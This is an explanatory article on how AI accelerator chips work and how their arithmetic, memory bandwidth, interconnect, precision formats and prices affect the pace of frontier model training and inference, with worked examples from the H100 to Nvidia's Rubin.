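# Faster AI chips and the pace of frontier model development

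## How an AI chip works and what its speed means

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers train every frontier model (a model among the most capable at its release) on thousands of these chips at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and computing, calls them "the most important physical input" to AI systems in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each generation is faster than the last.

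As AI chips get faster, developers are also buying more of them, running them for longer, spending more money and finding better algorithms. Many people conclude that chips set the pace at which models improve, but these other changes contribute too. Separating the causes requires some terms and one formula.

### What the chip computes

A neural network consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. To process text, the software cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. To multiply a list by a matrix, the software multiplies each entry in a column by the matching entry in the list, adds up the products, and repeats this for every column.

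LLaMA 3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Passing that list through one 8,192-by-8,192 matrix takes about 67 million multiplications and nearly as many additions, and the model has hundreds of matrices. The multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough circuits can do thousands of them at once. AI chips are designed more or less entirely around this idea. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model (an online textbook), describes a TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication with a stack of fast memory attached.

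A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure the amount of work in a computation, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

The FLOP/s figure in a chip's advertising measures only how fast the chip does arithmetic. According to *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, the chip is also limited by how fast data can move within it and how much data its memory can hold. For large models, the links to other chips are another limit.

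Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The units can't multiply numbers until those numbers arrive from memory. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Groq and Cerebras as exceptions, since their designs build the memory into the chip itself.

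Memory capacity affects speed. At two bytes per parameter, LLaMA 3-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, but an Nvidia H100 (the standard chip of 2023 and 2024) holds only 80, so the operator has to split the model across several chips, which must then exchange data at every step.

Chips exchange data over the interconnect, the links within a rack or across a data centre. During training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and must merge their results before any of them can continue. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns customers that a model stops scaling well once this communication takes longer than the computation. Beyond that point, faster arithmetic does little to speed up training.

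### Precision

Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) used to store each number. The table shows the value π is rounded to in one common format of each size, and how much memory 70 billion parameters take up in that format.

| Bits per number | Possible bit patterns | π (3.14159…) becomes | 70 billion parameters fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 3.140625 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 3.25 | 70 GB |
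| 4 | 16 | 3 | 35 GB |

Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding as coarse as storing π as 3, partly because small errors across billions of numbers tend to cancel. Developers also give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, so the sixteen available patterns have to cover only that block's range.

Halving the precision of a chip's arithmetic roughly doubles its throughput, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, and halves the bytes that the memory and links have to carry. This means comparisons between chips can mislead. If a manufacturer compares the 4-bit speed of a new chip with the 16-bit speed of an old one, a factor of about four comes from the number format alone, and a developer whose model needs 16 bits won't get that part of the speedup. Epoch AI thinks developers had used up most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, since common formats had already shrunk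 from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. It starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text and the software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Because the text already exists, the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter they fetch from memory in thousands of multiplications. Pretraining therefore relies heavily on arithmetic and suits an accelerator very well.

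In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because the model must write its attempts before they can be graded, much of the hardware's work in reinforcement learning is inference.

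Inference means running a model to produce output. The chip first reads the prompt, whose tokens are all known in advance, so this stage resembles pretraining. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters of a model like LLaMA 3-70B from memory again but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit at this stage.

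Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters serves them all. But each conversation needs its own cache of intermediate results for every token so far. How To Scale Your Model lists LLaMA 3-70B as having 80 layers, 8 cached heads per layer, 128 numbers per head, and two such sets, so every token adds 163,840 numbers to the cache, or about 330 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. For a model of that shape, a single conversation of 262,000 tokens would need a cache of about 86 gigabytes, more than an H100's entire memory.

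Contexts of that length are no longer unusual. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Each request in the index's workload has about 262,000 tokens already in the cache and some 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. This is typical of agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps. On this index one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much wider gap than in peak 8-bit arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that over the year to mid-2026 the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Both figures cover the same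 growing stock of chips, so the difference between them comes from the kind of job rather than the number of chips. The higher figure comes from a model of the hardware, however, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real GB300 system running the Kimi K3 model, throughput was about half of what the index implied.

### The compute in a training run

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. It follows from four quantities:

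training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak FLOP/s that a real job achieves. The formula needs it because real jobs fall short of the datasheet figure, which *Transformative AI and Compute* cautions is a best case.

Take 100,000 H100s. Each has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to Datarax's *Roofline Model* (the documentation of a software library), or 10¹⁵ in round numbers. Suppose that the run achieves 40% utilisation and lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then:

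100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips for this run would cost $3.4 billion. That is a realistic order of magnitude, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion. The paper put its power demand at about 300 megawatts.

If the developer replaces every chip with one that has twice the peak speed, and utilisation stays the same, it can do a bigger run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, finish the original run in 50 days, or finish it in 100 days with half the chips. Only the bigger run raises training compute. If the new chip's memory and links have not sped up as much as its peak, so that utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, training runs only 1.5 times as fast.

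The developer could also have doubled the total by buying another 100,000 H100s or by running the old ones for 200 days. The doubling alone doesn't show which of these happened, and people who credit faster chips with all the growth in training compute overlook the other two possibilities.

Price-performance is the computing speed bought per dollar spent on chips. A developer on a fixed budget gains no computing speed from a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, which lets analysts add up different chips. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of its chip research, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, about 65% more than in the quarter before, and that their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The increase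 in the number of chips accounts for a factor of 1.65 in that doubling, and better chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

### From a faster chip to less time for safety work

The worry about fast chips is that they make jobs faster or cheaper, so developers use more compute, which yields more capable models. If those models arrive sooner, the people who test them, oversee them and write rules for them have less time. The effect can weaken at each step, and the losses multiply.

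A program may use only a fraction of a chip's speed. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gives the example of a program that reaches 330 trillion FLOP/s on a chip that can sustain about 2,000 trillion.

Cheaper jobs need not lead to more computing either, since a company could keep the savings. This seems unlikely at present, because Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But the extra capacity may well go to serving paying customers rather than training the next model. It may also sit unused for a while, which could create a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing capacity that would let capability jump once a restraint lifts or someone finds a missing method.

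Testing whether more compute yields a more capable model requires a measure of capability. One of the two common measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Its scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI computes the ECI using only test scores and no compute data, so researchers can compare it with compute without circular reasoning.

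The nonprofit evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

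*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's latest update, the time horizon was about a working week in November 2026 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty about human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. High ECI scores also call for some caution. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test of six models on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

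Capability can also rise without faster chips. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If algorithms have become twice as efficient since then, the run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. METR's staff, who had access to internal data, looked for the source of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate (somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times) and that faster growth in compute was not the reason. They attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so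 outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The last step in the chain is how capability affects the time left for safety work. Faster chips speed up only some of that work. The roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's time-horizon evaluations should take about a day of machine time, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because people have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. A chip twice as fast would save METR perhaps half a day. More staff can make up some of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Lawmakers have also tried compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal or voluntary duty applies. The 100-day run in the example would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP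 on its 29th day, or on its 15th with chips twice as fast.

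## What specification sheets and prices show about each chip generation

Peak FLOP/s per chip is the only one of the four terms in the training compute formula that a new chip generation changes directly. Manufacturers publish this figure in specification sheets. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a dataset of more than 180 accelerators, draws on these sheets and takes release prices from news coverage and price archives.

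The table gives speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, taken from Epoch AI's chart data and, for Rubin, from Nvidia's current product page. GB200 and GB300 are both Blackwell-generation products, and their figures are for a single GPU. The last column shows how much computing a dollar buys, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Epoch AI calculated these values, and the P100's follows from its estimate that a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as a P100.

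| Chip | Released | 32-bit peak | 16-bit peak | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 | 0.06 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 90 | 2,500 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | – |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 160 | 1,300 | – |
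| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | – | 920 | 5.88 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | – | 670 | 4.38 |

Over ten years, the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose about 190-fold, while its peak 32-bit speed rose only twelvefold. The H100 tripled the A100's 16-bit speed in about two years, but the GB300 was no faster than the GB200 at 16-bit precision.

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed across AI hardware grows by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its data list ordinary 16-bit circuits separately from tensor cores (special circuits for multiplying matrices), and it treats the gain from tensor cores as additional to the trend. This probably explains why the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's flagships grew faster, by about 46% a year from the V100 to Rubin. R&D World's summary of the 2025 AI Index (Stanford University's yearly survey of the field) gives a doubling time of 1.9 years, or 44% a year.

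### Where the speed came from

Specialised circuits gave the biggest single jump in speed. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, whereas a tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100, which has both kinds of circuit. At 16 bits, its ordinary circuits reach 31 trillion FLOP/s and its tensor cores reach 120 trillion, almost four times as much. The ordinary circuits are only about 1.5 times as fast as the P100's.

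That was largely a one-off gain, since every later flagship already had tensor cores. From the H100 to the GB200, most of the gain came from using more silicon. A chip factory prints each chip through a mask called a reticle, which limits how large one piece of silicon (a die) can be. The H100 is a single die close to that limit, and for Blackwell, Nvidia joined two such dies in one package. Peak 16-bit speed rose 2.5 times. The second die accounts for a factor of 2, and everything else combined accounts for a factor of about 1.25.

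According to Nvidia's description of the architecture, Rubin also has two dies at the size limit, so its extra transistors have to be smaller. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives the total as 336 billion, which is 1.6 times the GB300's count in the technical write-up *Vera Rubin NVL72*. Rubin's 16-bit peak is also 1.6 times the GB300's, so Nvidia got no more 16-bit arithmetic out of each transistor than it did a year earlier.

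Newer chips also draw more power. The H100 uses about 700 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia has raised Rubin's limit by 500 watts to 2,300 watts, partly to run the chip at higher clock speeds. If that is right, power per chip has more than tripled in four years, while 16-bit speed has quadrupled.

Lower precision is the remaining source of speed gains. Epoch AI found that accelerators were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores as they were at 32 bits, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Each halving below 16 bits therefore less than doubled the speed, at least on chips sold up to 2023. Some of the gain also comes from the tensor cores, but manufacturers tend to add them together with lower-precision formats, so specification sheets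 alone can't show exactly how much each contributed.

### Rubin's gain depends on the number format

When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, it claimed 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for 4-bit training and 5 times for 4-bit inference (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, 2026). The gain in other formats can be calculated from Nvidia's own table. The Blackwell column below is for the GB200, in trillions of operations per second. Its 8-bit figure is an estimate based on speed doubling each time the number of bits is halved, which fits the 16-bit and 4-bit figures.

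| Format | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6× |
| 8-bit, dense | about 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5× |
| 4-bit, dense | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5× |
| 4-bit, dense on Blackwell and sparse on Rubin | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5× |

Dense speed figures count only the multiplications a chip performs, while sparse figures also count those it is assumed to skip because the numbers involved are close to zero. Nvidia's footnotes list Rubin's training speeds as dense and its inference speed as sparse. The fivefold claim therefore compares a sparse figure for Rubin with a dense figure for Blackwell.

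Skipping numbers can still be useful. Rubin's format drops two out of every four, and Nvidia claims that most models can run this way without changes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference. Nvidia supported the claim there with its own benchmark results and one pair of generated images, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Developers who avoid the method because they don't trust it get a 3.5-fold gain.

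A developer who trains at 16 bits gets a speedup of only 1.6 times. Nvidia evidently devoted most of Rubin's new transistors to the shorter formats, because Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. On 8-bit integers, however, Rubin performs only 250 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, about an eighth of what the H100 can do. A company whose software relies on 8-bit integers would have to convert it to another format to benefit from the new chip.

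So no single number describes how much faster a chip generation is. *Vera Rubin NVL72* hypothesizes that most programs will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the GB300 without special tuning. That range is probably a better starting point than 3.5 for anyone who hasn't already moved to 4 bits.

### What a dollar buys

New chips also cost more than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

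performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The sums cover 24 kinds of chip and give more weight to those on which buyers spent more. The result therefore describes what buyers got, and an excellent chip that hardly anyone bought barely affects it.

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip doesn't score higher merely for using shorter numbers. The H100, for example, can perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, and both come to 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second.

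Counting bit-operations works well as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, which isn't the case on Rubin. Its 16-bit figure gives 64,000 trillion bit-operations per second, while its 8-bit and 4-bit figures both give 140,000 trillion. Analysts who use the higher value, as seems natural for a peak measure, will credit Rubin with a gain that 16-bit users can't get. The GB300 already has the same problem to a lesser degree. Epoch AI rates it at roughly 200 times the P100, which works out at about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. That is 50% more than the GB200, even though the two chips are equal at 16 bits. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed is therefore 3.5 times the GB200's but only about 2.3 times the GB300's.

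Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was very uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The estimate falls to about 40% a year if it is calculated from only the first and last quarters, when performance per dollar was 560 billion and 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second.

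Performance per dollar rises in spurts because new chips improve it more than price cuts on existing ones do. Epoch AI's price for an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a buyer who waited nearly three years to buy the same chip got only about 25% more performance per dollar. A GB200 offered 76% more than the H100, and a GB300 offered 133% more. By the last quarter of 2025, these two chips accounted for nearly four-fifths of spending. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at launch and delivers 200 times the performance.

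By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 offer 5.9 and 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar. The TPU is slightly slower than an H100 at 16 bits, so its advantage comes entirely from its lower cost, which the figures imply is around $4,000 for Google. But Epoch AI uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, whereas its Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. The comparison is fair for Google when it trains its own models. A customer renting a TPU also pays Google's margin, so the advantage over an H100 would be much smaller.

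These prices exclude the server, the network and the building. A developer planning a data centre has to buy those too, and their prices may not fall at the same pace as the chip's.

### Memory, links and energy

Chips' arithmetic speed has improved faster than their memory, a lag engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI found that for accelerators released between 2010 and 2023, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory bandwidth each took about 4 years to double.

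The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has recently stopped growing, at least at 16 bits. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory, a Blackwell chip 8, and Rubin 19.2. That is a 5.8-fold rise in four years, while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose fourfold. But 8-bit arithmetic speed rose 8.8-fold, so the gap is still growing for developers who use the shorter formats. Memory capacity stayed at 288 gigabytes from the GB300 to Rubin. AMD's MI455X, which went on sale in 2026, has 432 gigabytes and reads 23.3 terabytes per second.

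The links between chips have lagged further behind. In 2016 the P100 could exchange 160 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and Rubin can exchange 3,000, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. The links became 19 times as fast while 16-bit arithmetic became 190 times as fast.

Energy efficiency matters because many data centres can't get more electricity quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits. Four years of 40% annual gains would multiply that by 3.8, to about 5.4 trillion. If Rubin draws the reported 2,300 watts, it delivers only 1.7 trillion per watt at 16 bits and 7.6 trillion at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure is 2.7 times the H100's 2.8 trillion, still short of the 3.8-fold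 gain expected from the trend. Developers beat the trend only if they also switch to a shorter format. Going from 16 bits on the H100 to 8 on Rubin, or from 8 to 4, gives about 5.4 times as much arithmetic per watt.

The 2,300-watt figure may overstate the power a Rubin chip uses in practice. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip for everything on the site, including processors, network switches and cooling. The chips would presumably have to run below their power limit most of the time. They would then also run below their peak speed at least some of the time, so their true efficiency is hard to determine from published figures.

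### After Rubin

Nvidia's next announced product is Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia originally planned a package with four dies, 1 terabyte of memory and a speed of 100,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. That is twice Rubin's headline speed, but it uses twice as many dies, so almost none of the planned gain would come from better circuits.

Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra is still uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites reports that Nvidia has dropped the four-die design for one with two dies, and is testing versions with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory because suppliers can't make enough advanced memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rack that houses the chip to be delayed until 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but didn't address the delay. AMD plans to release its MI500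 in the second half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues*.

Such plans can change substantially, as they did for Rubin. Nvidia's target for its memory bandwidth was 13 terabytes per second in March 2025, 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026. In September 2026 Nvidia cut the published figure to 19.2 without an announcement, as TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) describes, and lowered the link speed from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. The version of Rubin on Nvidia's standard eight-chip board has a lower memory bandwidth, about 16 terabytes per second per chip. A forecast based on the January figure would have been about 15% too high for the best version of a chip already in production.

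Some past sources of speed, such as lower precision, are running out. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings. Only two more remain before each number is a single bit, and a 2-bit number can take just four values. Nvidia appears to expect this limit. At Hot Chips, it described a path from 8-bit numbers in 2023 through 4-bit numbers to sparsity in 2026, according to ServeTheHome. On Rubin, using sparsity to skip half the numbers raises the listed speed from 35,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second. That is about 1.4 times as fast, whereas another halving of precision might have doubled the speed.

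Packing in more silicon and power creates a heat problem. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin chips, so at 2,300 watts each the chips alone could draw 166 kilowatts, about as much as 140 American homes. Nvidia cools the rack with liquid that enters at 45 °C. It has also added hardware that evens out sudden surges in power demand, which lowers peak power by 13% when training a language model. Nvidia expects this and other measures to let operators install up to 40% more chips on the same power supply. That would increase a site's total computing power without making each chip faster.

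Physics also limits how little energy computation can use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. At 2,300 watts and its dense 4-bit peak, Rubin uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, more than 20 million times as much. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take about 50 years. But the practical minimum for today's kind of chip is much higher, because one multiplication involves many bits and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Efficiency gains could therefore slow much sooner, and the memory shortage and the heat in each rack are more immediate obstacles.

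### What peak figures leave out

Peak figures leave out utilisation. Estimates cited by Epoch AI typically put it between 20% and 70% in training, depending on the size of the model and how developers divide it among the chips. That range is wider than the gap between some neighbouring generations. For example, a well-tuned job on an H100 at 60% of its 16-bit peak would outperform a badly tuned one on a GB200 at 20%.

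Peak figures can also understate a new chip's advantage. Nvidia projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200 chips. That factor of 4 is more than the 3.5 that dense 4-bit arithmetic would give. If the projection is correct, the rest most likely comes from faster memory and links, since chips holding different experts have to exchange a lot of data. Nvidia also advertises ten times as many tokens per megawatt in inference. Both figures are Nvidia's projections, and TechRadar notes that the company has not said whether it recalculated its inference claims after cutting the bandwidth. Benchmarks that run the same work on both chips are a better test.

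Peak figures don't reflect reliability, though it affects how much work a chip does in a year. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's earlier systems had to go offline for hours for a full health check, whereas Rubin can run its checks while it keeps working. In a 100-day training run on thousands of chips, saving a few hours on each machine could be worth more than a small increase in FLOP/s.

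## Why a faster chip does not speed up a model in proportion

A chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten those waits. The speedup a job gets from a new chip therefore depends on what limited its speed on the old one.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave programmers a simple way to work out which limit applies. Suppose a job needs F FLOP of arithmetic and moves M bytes between the memory and the arithmetic units. A chip with a peak of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second needs at least F ÷ P seconds for the arithmetic and M ÷ B seconds for the data. A well-written program does both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

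time = max(F ÷ P, M ÷ B)

Dividing the work F by this time gives the speed:

speed = min(P, B × F ÷ M)

The ratio F ÷ M, in FLOP per byte, is the job's arithmetic intensity. Speed rises in proportion to intensity until intensity reaches P ÷ B, then stays flat. Memory bandwidth limits jobs below that point, and arithmetic speed limits jobs above it.

At 16 bits, an H100 must do about 295 FLOP for each byte it fetches from memory to stay fully busy (990 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s). Multiplying two large matrices easily exceeds that, because each number the chip fetches takes part in many multiplications. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that two square 8-bit matrices need about 900 rows and columns each to keep an H100 fully busy.

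Generating text for one user is at the opposite extreme. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or 1 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100 reaches 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak. According to *GQLA* (2026), Nvidia's export-restricted H20-3e has roughly a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H800, a close relative of the H100, but higher memory bandwidth. By the roofline model, the H20-3e should be faster than the H800 at this task.

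A job limited by memory bandwidth runs 5.7 times as fast on Rubin as on the H100, at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Because 8-bit arithmetic improved more than memory bandwidth, the intensity an 8-bit job needs to keep the chip busy rose from about 590 to 910 FLOP per byte. A job with an intensity of 700 keeps an H100 busy but leaves Rubin waiting for data, and runs 6.8 times as fast on Rubin. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this threshold also rose between the A100 and the H100.

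### Amdahl's law

The roofline model assumes that the chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time. When one part of a job has to finish before the next can start, the times add up instead. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, covers this case. If a fraction f of the time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

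A training step might take 10 seconds, with 7 seconds spent on arithmetic and 3 on exchanging data between chips. A new chip that does the arithmetic 3.5 times as fast, the gain Nvidia claims for 4-bit training on Rubin, would cut the arithmetic to 2 seconds. The data exchange would still take 3 seconds, so the step would take 5 seconds and training would run twice as fast.

If the next generation makes only arithmetic faster, by another factor of 3.5, the step takes 3.6 seconds, a further speedup of only 1.4 times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the 3 seconds of communication. Faster links can help more than their own speedup suggests. If the first new chip had also come with links 1.5 times as fast, the step would have taken 4 seconds instead of 5.

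### Generating tokens for one user

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible time as:

time per token = (bytes of parameters + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table is for a dense model with 30 billion parameters and a conversation so short that the cache hardly matters. It uses Rubin's current published bandwidth and includes the higher January figure for comparison.

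| Chip and format | Parameters fill | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 30 GB | 3.35 | 112 |
| H100, 4-bit | 15 GB | 3.35 | 223 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 30 GB | 19.2 | 640 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 15 GB | 19.2 | 1,280 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, January figure | 15 GB | 22 | 1,470 |

The ceiling rises from 112 to 1,280 tokens per second, or 11.5-fold. Bandwidth contributes a factor of 5.7 and the shorter format a factor of 2. With the January figure, bandwidth contributes a factor of 6.6 and the total increase is 13-fold. An operator can get the factor of 2 without a new chip by storing the parameters at 4 bits on an H100, if the model still performs well enough at that precision.

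Peak FLOP/s does not affect this result, because reading the parameters takes much longer than the arithmetic. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak would do the 60 billion FLOP for each token in about 0.03 milliseconds, while reading the parameters takes 9 milliseconds.

The speedup is smaller in a long conversation, because storing the parameters in fewer bits does not shrink the cache. With a 15-gigabyte cache that stays in its original format, the H100's ceiling drops from 112 to 74 tokens per second and Rubin's from 1,280 to 640. Rubin's ceiling is then 8.6 times the H100's.

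An operator can beat these ceilings by splitting the parameters among several chips, which then read their shares simultaneously. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes some microseconds however little data it carries. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the trade-off, which in its simplest form is:

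time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × bandwidth)

Adding chips reduces the second term but lengthens the exchanges in the first, so beyond some number of chips, generation slows down. For LLaMA 3-70B at 8 bits, Erdil puts the highest possible speed at 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s, 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s. Peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, but the highest possible generation speed rose by 45%.

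When an operator uses the number of chips that generates text fastest, speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Doubling the bandwidth makes generation 26% faster. If the same rule holds for Rubin, its extra bandwidth and the shorter format would together raise the top speed by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 11.5 on a single chip. The rule is only a rough guide because it ignores the cache and assumes that communication between chips takes as long as before. But it fits Groq's chips well. They have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Erdil found them two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based service.

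### Serving many users

When an operator answers many users at once, Erdil's formula for a single chip, leaving the cache aside, is:

time per token = max(bytes of parameters ÷ bandwidth, 2 × parameters × users ÷ peak FLOP/s)

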